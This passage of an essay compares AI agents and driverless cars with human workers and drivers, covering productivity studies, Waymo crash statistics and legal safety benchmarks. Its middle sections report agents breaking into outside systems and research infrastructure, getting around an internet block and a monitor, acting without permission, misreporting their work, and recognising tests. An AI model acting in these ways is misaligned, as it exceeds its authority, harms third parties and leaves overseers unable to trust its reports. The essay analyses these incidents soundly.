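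Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's tasks give lengths 41 and 33 times greater. Part of this gap arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and a company's own experts work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, according to estimates Naam cites. After allowing for the full factor of ten, the projections would still be three or four times too long. His OpenAI figure is only a rough estimate because it includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

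The research organisation Epoch AI got a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. The index can rank models correctly against each other even when the best of them falls short of the person whose job is in question.

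### Twice the code

Most companies that adopt coding agents count what the agents and their users produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The company reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month.

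He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing as developers gained experience. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The added changes were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish the exact size of the effect. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

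The share of changes that the company later reverted stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not fall. But the number of changes about doubled, so the number reverted did too. At a revert rate of 2%, for example, it would have risen from 20 of 1,000 changes a month to about 42 of 2,090. People also revert only the changes whose faults they notice, and they were looking less closely. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to read, the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code across 224 organisations, whether or not AI had written the code.

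The company counted the time developers saved, but not the extra work for reviewers and for whoever will have to repair the code in a few years. He and his colleagues acknowledge that the number of merged changes is only a proxy for productivity. It is a weaker proxy once managers have made it a target.

The gains from AI are smaller for finished products than for code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At those figures, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. The extra code may have improved the products in ways that downloads don't measure, or its benefits may come later. But two companies with the same results could report very different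 gains if one measured coding activity and the other measured downloads.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that agents at OpenAI were running 3.1 times as long, but that OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science. In a survey of its researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are evidence of how useful the agents feel to the researchers, who may misjudge how useful they actually are.

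### What a win rate counts

One way to measure value more directly is to ask experts which piece of work they prefer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their real work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the professionals' work with a model's, without knowing which was which. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models' finished work was approaching the experts' in quality.

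The blind comparison resembles Volokh's contest for judges, and the human benchmark is demanding. But a win rate is the share of comparisons in which the graders preferred the model's work, so every comparison counts the same. Suppose a model and an accountant each write the same 100 reports for a firm's clients. The graders prefer the model's version in 60 cases, and in each of these it is worth £100 more to the client than the accountant's. In 39 cases it is worth £100 less, and in the last it recommends an illegal tax scheme that costs the client £50,000. The model has a win rate of 60%, but its reports leave the clients nearly £48,000 worse off overall than the accountant's would have.

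OpenAI separately had experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost and sort its failures by severity, from acceptable but weaker than the expert's work to catastrophic if used. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic. At that rate, a model that loses 60 of 100 comparisons would produce roughly two catastrophic results per 100 tasks. This figure is much more useful than the win rate for judging safety. However, the experts graded only the model's failures, so we can't tell how often the professionals' own work would have been catastrophic, or whether the model is safer than they are.

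The graders also saw only the finished work, so a better report would still have won if the agent had read confidential files to write it.

### Actions that nobody authorised

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which agents had acted without authorisation. In the largest, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Anadolu Agency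 reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused most work with its most capable models.

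These agents were capable, and doing the damage in the Hugging Face case took considerable skill. A weaker agent would have been safer there because it would have failed. Greater skill can therefore make an agent more dangerous if it does not respect the limits of its task. Greene saw this difficulty in delegating open-ended tasks.

One incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible, as when an isolated agent reached the internet. But calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much work the agents did. Five incidents in a million tasks is a rate a hundred times higher than five in a hundred million. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were working about 11 times as long per researcher as they had earlier, so the number of incidents could have risen elevenfold even if the agents had become no more likely to overstep. The 700 agents also shouldn't be counted as 700 independent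 failures, because they had been exchanging messages.

Comparing agents with people requires still more information, because employees overstep too. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 clerks catches four of them each year reading a neighbour's medical records. To find out whether agents would be safer, the hospital would have to give them the same access for the same amount of work, and be as likely to catch an agent as a clerk. Few clerks work under a monitor that would notice a violation within 15 minutes, and this difference alone could make agents look worse. On the other hand, companies may not find every incident or disclose those they find. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI expected it might uncover more incidents. Even an accurate rate could hide a small risk of serious harm if most incidents were trivial.

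Simulations can show how often agents overstep, because the testers know the total number of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran GPT-6 Astra many times in an artificial computer network, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and less capable model. These rates do not show whether either model oversteps more often than a human security tester would. The testers also designed the situation to tempt the model, and ordinary office work may rarely be like that.

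### A model that was better at finishing the job

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, following the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing demanding tasks from start to finish without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of whether a model does what people want. It went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside services when this might be unsafe, and did not always report truthfully what it had done.

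Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. If an agent repairing a booking website lacks a password, the safe response is to stop and ask the owner. If it asks 20 times in a day and she takes three minutes to answer each time, she loses an hour. An agent that always finds another way in would save her that hour, but it might eventually use somebody else's account. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

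OpenAI applied a safety threshold, so the model's greater ability could not make up for its failure to stay within scope. The case is stronger evidence than most that efficiency and safety can diverge, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model. It doesn't show how far they diverged, since the press accounts give no scores.

By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's own account of its tests, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. If an agent reports that the website is repaired but omits that it never managed to test the payment page, the owner cannot check the work properly.

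In both cases OpenAI compared the new model with an older one. A business considering an agent for a clerk's job would want a comparison with the clerk. The tests may also be getting less informative, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its scores will make it look safer than it is.

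## The crash record of driverless cars

It is easier to compare driverless cars with drivers than AI agents with clerks, because the cars and the people use the same streets and public authorities keep crash records for both. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, whose taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2026 it had about 4,000 cars and sold more than 500,000 trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas:

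| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, while average drivers would have been in about 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and includes injuries to people inside and outside its cars.

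The method has passed peer review. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a study of the first 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data fit this finding, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts.

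### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rates come from police crash reports and official estimates of how far people drive. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven few miles, so the results apply only to surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

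Police reports miss many human crashes, whereas Waymo must report even its minor crashes to the federal government. By a national estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.47 (1/0.68) to account for them. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if any of those went unreported, these rates are too low.

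Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a driverless fleet in San Francisco that used streets with lower crash rates than the county average in early tests. After the taxi service opened to the public, the fleet drove more in dense districts, and the benchmark for its routes rose to over 30% above the county average. Without the weighting, a company could improve its apparent record by keeping its cars out of the city centre. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

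Even with these adjustments, the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.56 and 0.67. Its advantage is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because human drivers have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. That city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes in the benchmark. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%.

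### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, addressed the reporting problem by filtering company crash reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports filed between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property and events such as a car driving over debris, which left 736 crashes. After reading the description of each, they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police about 159 of them. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a person at the wheel.

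Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than the police-reported rate for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues remove minor crashes from Waymo's, and the two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes.

This is good evidence, but only partly independent, because both methods use Waymo's mileage and crash reports that the companies write themselves. The wording of those reports may matter. Jang had a language model read them and say which vehicle had struck the other. The points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of them. A comparison based on tows would also make the driverless cars look worse than they are. In Jang's data,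 only the driverless car was towed after 791 crashes and only the other vehicle after 159, probably because companies send a truck for any car that can't continue by itself.

The two methods disagree about individual cities. These are the figures for injury crashes in the three where Waymo had driven most:

| City | Benchmark, Waymo | Reduction, Waymo | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues |
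|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 77% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 76% |

By Waymo's benchmark, San Francisco has the highest human injury rate of the three cities and Waymo's largest advantage. By the benchmark of Teoh and colleagues, it has the lowest rate and the smallest advantage. The correction for unreported injuries explains only part of the difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including places with quieter roads, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer one for San Francisco, since a taxi downtown should not be compared with a commuter in the suburbs. But the two studies, both careful, disagree about which city has gained most from driverless taxis.

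### Which drivers, in which cars

Average driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A city deciding whether to license the taxis can reasonably compare them with the average driver, because they would replace a mixture of drivers. A sober, experienced driver choosing between her own car and a taxi needs to know how she compares with the taxi. Nobody can calculate this directly, because even if crash records show which drivers were drunk, the number of miles driven drunk is unknown. Still, if she has half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars have about 64% fewer than she does. To match them, she would need less than a fifth of the average number, including crashes in which somebody else hits her.

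Crash rates depend on the car as well as the driver. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that have 10% fewer deaths than the average only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If a person could drive the same vehicle even more safely, the software would be adding risk that the braking offsets. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite a study that estimated an 11% higher crash rate when a driver-supervised automation feature was on than when it was off. Critics of Waymo make a similar objection, according to Infobae.

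*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. For every 100 claims against average drivers, there would therefore be 80 against drivers of the newer cars and 8 against Waymo over the same distance. Newer equipment, and whatever else distinguishes the people who own it, would account for only 20 of the 92 claims avoided, so better equipment is very unlikely to explain most of the difference. But the insurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, and the research doesn't show how safe a person would be driving one of Waymo's own cars.

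Empty trips also give driverless taxis an advantage unrelated to driving skill, because a crash on the way to collect a passenger can't injure anyone inside the car. Among the more severe crashes that Jang studied, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, but the share was 44% when the car was occupied. If the same ratio applied to all of Waymo's injury crashes, its 82% advantage would fall to about 72% with every car occupied. This is only a rough check, because trips with and without passengers may differ in other ways. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the record.

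Empty cars also add traffic. At the overall rates, a driverless taxi would be in as many injury crashes as the human-driven car it replaces only if it drove 5.6 times as far. But if its passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, the taxi replaces no car trip and only adds risk. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, therefore thinks that harm per head of population matters more than harm per mile.

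### Why deaths take longer to compare

In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues give a lower figure for the national death rate, 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024. The first figure is higher partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars twice, once for each car. Comparing a driverless fleet's fatal crash rate with the national death rate would therefore overstate the fleet's risk relative to human drivers.

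Waymo's cars had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. At the human rate they would have had about 1.1, with about a one in three chance of having none, so the clean record was weak evidence. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one. Waymo's cars did not stay free of fatal crashes for long. In September 2025 a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and an oncoming car hit and killed him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the crash still counts toward the fleet's rate, just as a similar crash would count toward the human rate.

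The distance needed also depends on how much safer the cars are. If their true rate of fatal crashes is 80% below the human one, about 290 million miles would give a good chance of showing that the cars' rate is lower. If it is only 20% below, the distance needed is about 6.5 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the following six months. At that pace, reaching 6.5 billion would take another three decades.

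Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate result on deaths, so it counts them with serious injuries. That category contains only about three crashes in 271 million miles, so at most about three were fatal. Human drivers would probably have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Even if all three of Waymo's were fatal, that would be half the human number, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Waymo also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations tested the software only in situations that human drivers got into.

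All these calculations assume that crashes are independent, but a common-cause failure, such as a faulty software update, could cause many at once. If Waymo's cars cut fatal crashes by 80%, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would avoid about 3.5 of them annually. An update that caused 35 fatal crashes in one afternoon would cancel ten years of that gain. The present record, which covers only earlier software, doesn't show whether such an update is likely. Koopman adds that the old record becomes a less reliable guide to the future with every new software version, type of vehicle or city.

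### Who bears the remaining risk

Koopman and Widen think that an acceptable driverless car must meet six conditions:

1. It has a positive risk balance, meaning that it causes no more total harm than people driving comparable vehicles in comparable conditions.
2. It transfers as little risk as possible between groups, and none onto vulnerable ones.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it drives defensively.
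4. It conforms to the industry's own safety standards.
5. No particular behaviour of the car creates an unreasonable risk.
6. Its maker deals with ethical questions, including openness about crashes and who takes the blame for them.

Total crash rates are mainly evidence about the first condition. To show why the others matter, Koopman and Widen imagine that automated vehicles halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They expect people would reject the cars despite the lives saved.

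They are probably right about the reaction, but the example combines two objections. Children would bear all the risk, and the pattern looks easy to fix, since the maker could program the cars to stop for school buses. A company that left such a fault in place would be to blame even if the victims were adults. If the fault could not be fixed, the choice would be much harder, because rejecting the cars would mean more deaths among everyone else. So the example gives a strong reason to find and fix such patterns, but a weaker one to ban cars that halve deaths.

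The crash record partly addresses the worry about risk transfer. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with a benchmark of 93. The figures were 9 compared with 65 for cyclists, and 8 compared with 43 for motorcyclists. On these figures, people outside the car have gained about as much safety as everyone else. The IIHS study includes too few such crashes to confirm this independently. Its cyclist result is based on three crashes, and is compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many.

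The category "pedestrian" is also too broad to settle the school-bus case, because it combines children with adults. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Koopman cites cases of driverless cars passing stopped school buses. A car that does this puts children at risk each time, but the injury figures include only the cases in which it hits a child. To test the third condition, a regulator would have to count these violations and compare their rate with the rate for human drivers.

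### The cost of waiting

In 2017 Kalra and Groves, of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones and, according to Waymo's summary, found that the earlier release could prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen credit them with popularising the idea that a 10% improvement on human drivers is enough.

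The argument depends on how early release affects later progress. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving, in which about 3,900 people a year now die. Cars that were 10% safer would save 390 lives a year, or 3,900 during a ten-year wait for better cars. If the better cars were 90% safer, they would save about 3,500 a year. An early scandal that stopped the programme and delayed them by more than 13 months would therefore lead to more deaths than the early release had prevented. Two crashes have each helped to end a company's driverless programme. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

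With cars already 80% safer, the same ten-year wait would lead to about 31,000 more deaths, and a scandal would have to delay the better cars by almost nine years to cancel the gain from early release. If Waymo's reduction in injuries extends to deaths, the case for waiting is much weaker than it was in 2017. The objection that early release endangers people today for the sake of people in the future is also weaker, because people today are already safer around these cars.

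But this holds only for Waymo, and a new company can't use Waymo's record to show that its own cars are ready. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so the available evidence may come from the best fleet. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, though neither company had driven much more than a million miles.

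People have accepted airbags even though they sometimes kill. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had caused 320 deaths in the United States by 2009 and saved over 50,000 lives by 2017. This supports Kalra and Groves, since waiting for a harmless airbag would have led to many more deaths than it prevented. But manufacturers also redesigned airbags when they learned whom the airbags were hurting, and Koopman and Widen ask for the same with driverless cars.

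After the IIHS study appeared, the head of an association of American state safety officials complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' crash record (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*). This is a fair complaint about some of the public, but it doesn't apply to Koopman, who sees no reason to hold a car back once it has met the threshold for each kind of harm.

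### When safe driving delays other people

Crash rates per mile don't measure travel time. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, so they probably arrive a little later than drivers who break it, but the company's safety results don't include travel times or delays to other people. City officials who hesitate to allow driverless taxis often mention disruption to traffic, according to Infobae.

The size of the delay could change the verdict. By the benchmark, Waymo avoids one injury crash about every 323,000 miles. If its careful driving delayed the passenger and the people behind her by a total of 20 seconds per mile, each avoided injury crash would take about 1,800 hours of people's time, roughly a year of full-time work. Some people might think that too much, since most of these injuries are minor, although about one in fifteen of the avoided crashes is serious. If the delay were 5 seconds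 per mile, the total would be about 450 hours, and far fewer people would object. People already accept some harm to save time. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay points out that a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles an hour on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but that society would not accept it.

Cautious driving can also cause crashes if the car brakes when nobody behind expects it. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that is hit from behind twice as often as human-driven cars. The company could blame the driver behind every time, but the crashes would still happen. Waymo's record doesn't show this pattern. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit its cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though chance could explain the difference. In Waymo's own data, rear-end collisions that caused injuries were 48% below the benchmark, the smallest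 clear reduction for any crash type. These collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. One would expect this if the cars rarely hit anyone from behind but can do little to stop others from hitting them.

A driverless car can also cause harm by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars stalled and obstructed traffic. Koopman and Widen had warned in 2024 that a large power cut affecting traffic lights could disable hundreds of cars at once.

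If 200 cars stall and each delays 50 people by 20 minutes, the total delay is about 3,300 hours. That seems small beside 841 fewer injury crashes, but one of those 10,000 people might be in an ambulance, and the total counts each minute of her delay the same as a commuter's. Robotaxis have blocked fire engines, and delays to emergency vehicles reduce safety as well as efficiency.

The safer car isn't necessarily the better driver, because driving well also means getting people where they are going without holding others up needlessly. British driving examiners can mark a learner down for undue hesitation. But a driver who gets everyone home a minute earlier and injures five times as many people is hardly better. A city could accept slightly slower trips in exchange for fewer injuries, and still require the company to move any stalled car within a few minutes, or at once if it is blocking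 a fire engine.

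## What the law and the public require

Someone with legal authority has to decide when a car drives well enough to go without a human driver. Governments and lawyers have proposed competing tests for this, which differ in the standard of human driving they compare the car to and in whether they judge a whole fleet or a single crash. Surveys suggest that much of the public would set a stricter test than any of these.

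### A positive balance of risks

In 2016 the German transport minister asked 14 people, among them lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and two car-company executives, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under the second, licensing such cars is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also calls a positive balance of risks. The benchmark is all human driving, including drunk and distracted driving. If human drivers would have caused 1,000 injuries, a fleet expected to cause 999 equally serious ones would pass. Saving time could not make up for causing more harm than human drivers. Because the rule depends on what licensing promises, a forecast can satisfy it before the cars have any record.

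The commission also cared about who suffers the harm. It prohibited "offsetting" victims, so a car must not sacrifice one person to save several. But it thought that programming cars in advance to keep casualties low could be justified if this "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. If such programming cut the yearly risk of death from 40 in a million to 20 for pedestrians and to 30 for cyclists, both groups would be safer. Read literally, though, the condition would fail because the reductions are unequal. The commission's own reasoning supports only a weaker condition, that nobody's risk should rise.

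A government may license cars that pass the test, but the commission did not think that passing justifies making people use them. Compulsory use "cannot be justified solely by the general enhancement of safety", because people are free to refuse a technology and may enjoy driving. The commission added, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". This rejects the second premise of the argument for delegation, at least where safety is the only thing the machine does better. The reply is that a driver's freedom also endangers other people. If human drivers injured five times as many pedestrians as the machines did, someone would have to explain to pedestrians why the pleasure of driving justified the extra injuries. The commission left this question to democratic decision.

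Under a separate rule on common-cause failure, automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks and built-in weaknesses would not "lastingly shatter people's confidence in road transport". A positive balance of risks would not by itself meet this condition.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain chose a stricter benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the transport secretary must publish principles for judging whether it can. These must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads in Great Britain than there would be without the cars. Robotaxis could meet the first aim but not the second if they mainly replaced train journeys and so added traffic.

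The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and leave out "or higher". The consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and ministers plan to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Britain therefore has a legal benchmark but no final principles for applying it.

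The choice of benchmark had been disputed for years. The Scottish and English Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted on three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The commissions' joint report also discusses the view that all three benchmarks were too low. When a later government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

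The department's two main reasons for not asking for more are that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent, and that a stricter British rule would delay cars that might save lives. The first reason seems weak, because "half as many serious injuries as careful drivers cause" is a clear standard. The department answers that British trials are too small to show whether a car meets any such number, and that the crashes would happen only after the car had been authorised. This is a good objection to a numerical test for authorisation, but it is less convincing for the annual performance review that the Act also requires, because by then there will be a record to examine.

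The draft lists ten kinds of behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to the emergency services, instead of counting crashes. One principle is that the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would rule out cars that halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths. Unlike the German condition, it allows some groups to gain more than others. Another principle is that any comparison with people should use British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's published comparisons use average drivers, so they would not meet this standard.

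Because the test judges behaviour, it can be used before a car has driven far. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering something similar, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. But the department also assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the cars together will be as safe as careful drivers. Long experience of how people drive after passing a test supports this kind of inference for human drivers, but the inference is weaker for a fleet in which many cars could fail from the same cause.

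### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated cars. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical texts. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement. An official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle rules, lists the version under the 1958 agreement as Regulation No. 185.

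The draft that the British department quotes requires, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. The rules contain no fixed set of driving tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, and no single approach counts as better.

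Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement with different benchmarks. One might compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, and the other might simulate how quickly a careful person would brake. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method is best. But under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, so an approval authority that accepts a weak argument accepts it for all of them. The 1998 agreement does not include this mutual recognition.

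### How much safer a careful driver is

The difference between an average and a careful driver matters because careful drivers appear to crash less often. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, estimated the gap from an American study that recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars. He calls a driver who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious a "model driver". He calculated that people drove this way about 18.7% of the time, but that only 12.3% of the crashes happened then. The model driver's crash rate is therefore about two-thirds of the overall rate (0.123/0.187), or 13.5 crashes per million miles instead of 20.2.

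Nearly all of this difference comes from attention. Removing only drunk driving lowers the rate from 20.2 to 20.1, while removing distraction lowers it to 13.5. But the study counted even bumps that caused no damage, and alcohol probably matters far more in fatal crashes. People with a child in the back seat crashed about half as often as the model driver, perhaps because they drove more gently or seldom had children with them late at night.

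On these figures, a "careful and competent" standard requires about a third fewer crashes than average. This is much stricter than the German rule, but Waymo's fleet appears safe enough to pass either test easily.

### One crash under two tests

The tests so far judge a type of car or a fleet. Koopman and Widen would also judge each crash by comparing the car's driving with what a reasonable driver would have done. They would hold the company liable for the harm if a person who drove that way would have been liable for negligence.

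Suppose a self-driving fleet has 80 injury crashes over 100 million miles in a city where human drivers would have had 400. In one of the 80, a car passes a parked ice-cream van at the legal limit of 30 miles an hour and hits a boy who runs out from behind it. The fleet easily passes the aggregate test because it has 80% fewer crashes than people would. But the car fails the reasonable driver test because careful drivers slow down near an ice-cream van.

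The opposite can happen too. Suppose another fleet has 440 crashes over the same distance, 10% more than human drivers would have. In one of them, a lorry runs into the fleet's car while it is waiting at a red light. The car did nothing wrong in that crash, but the fleet has a negative balance of risks and should lose its licence.

It makes sense to use the aggregate test for licences and the reasonable driver test for compensation. The boy's family gains nothing from the 320 crashes that did not happen, and a woman who has driven for thirty years without a crash still has to pay if she runs a red light and hurts someone. Comparing the car with a driver may also spare the family an expensive argument about how engineers should have designed the software. The tests conflict only if the company offers the fleet's record as a defence against the family, or if a regulator bans the fleet because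 of one negligent crash.

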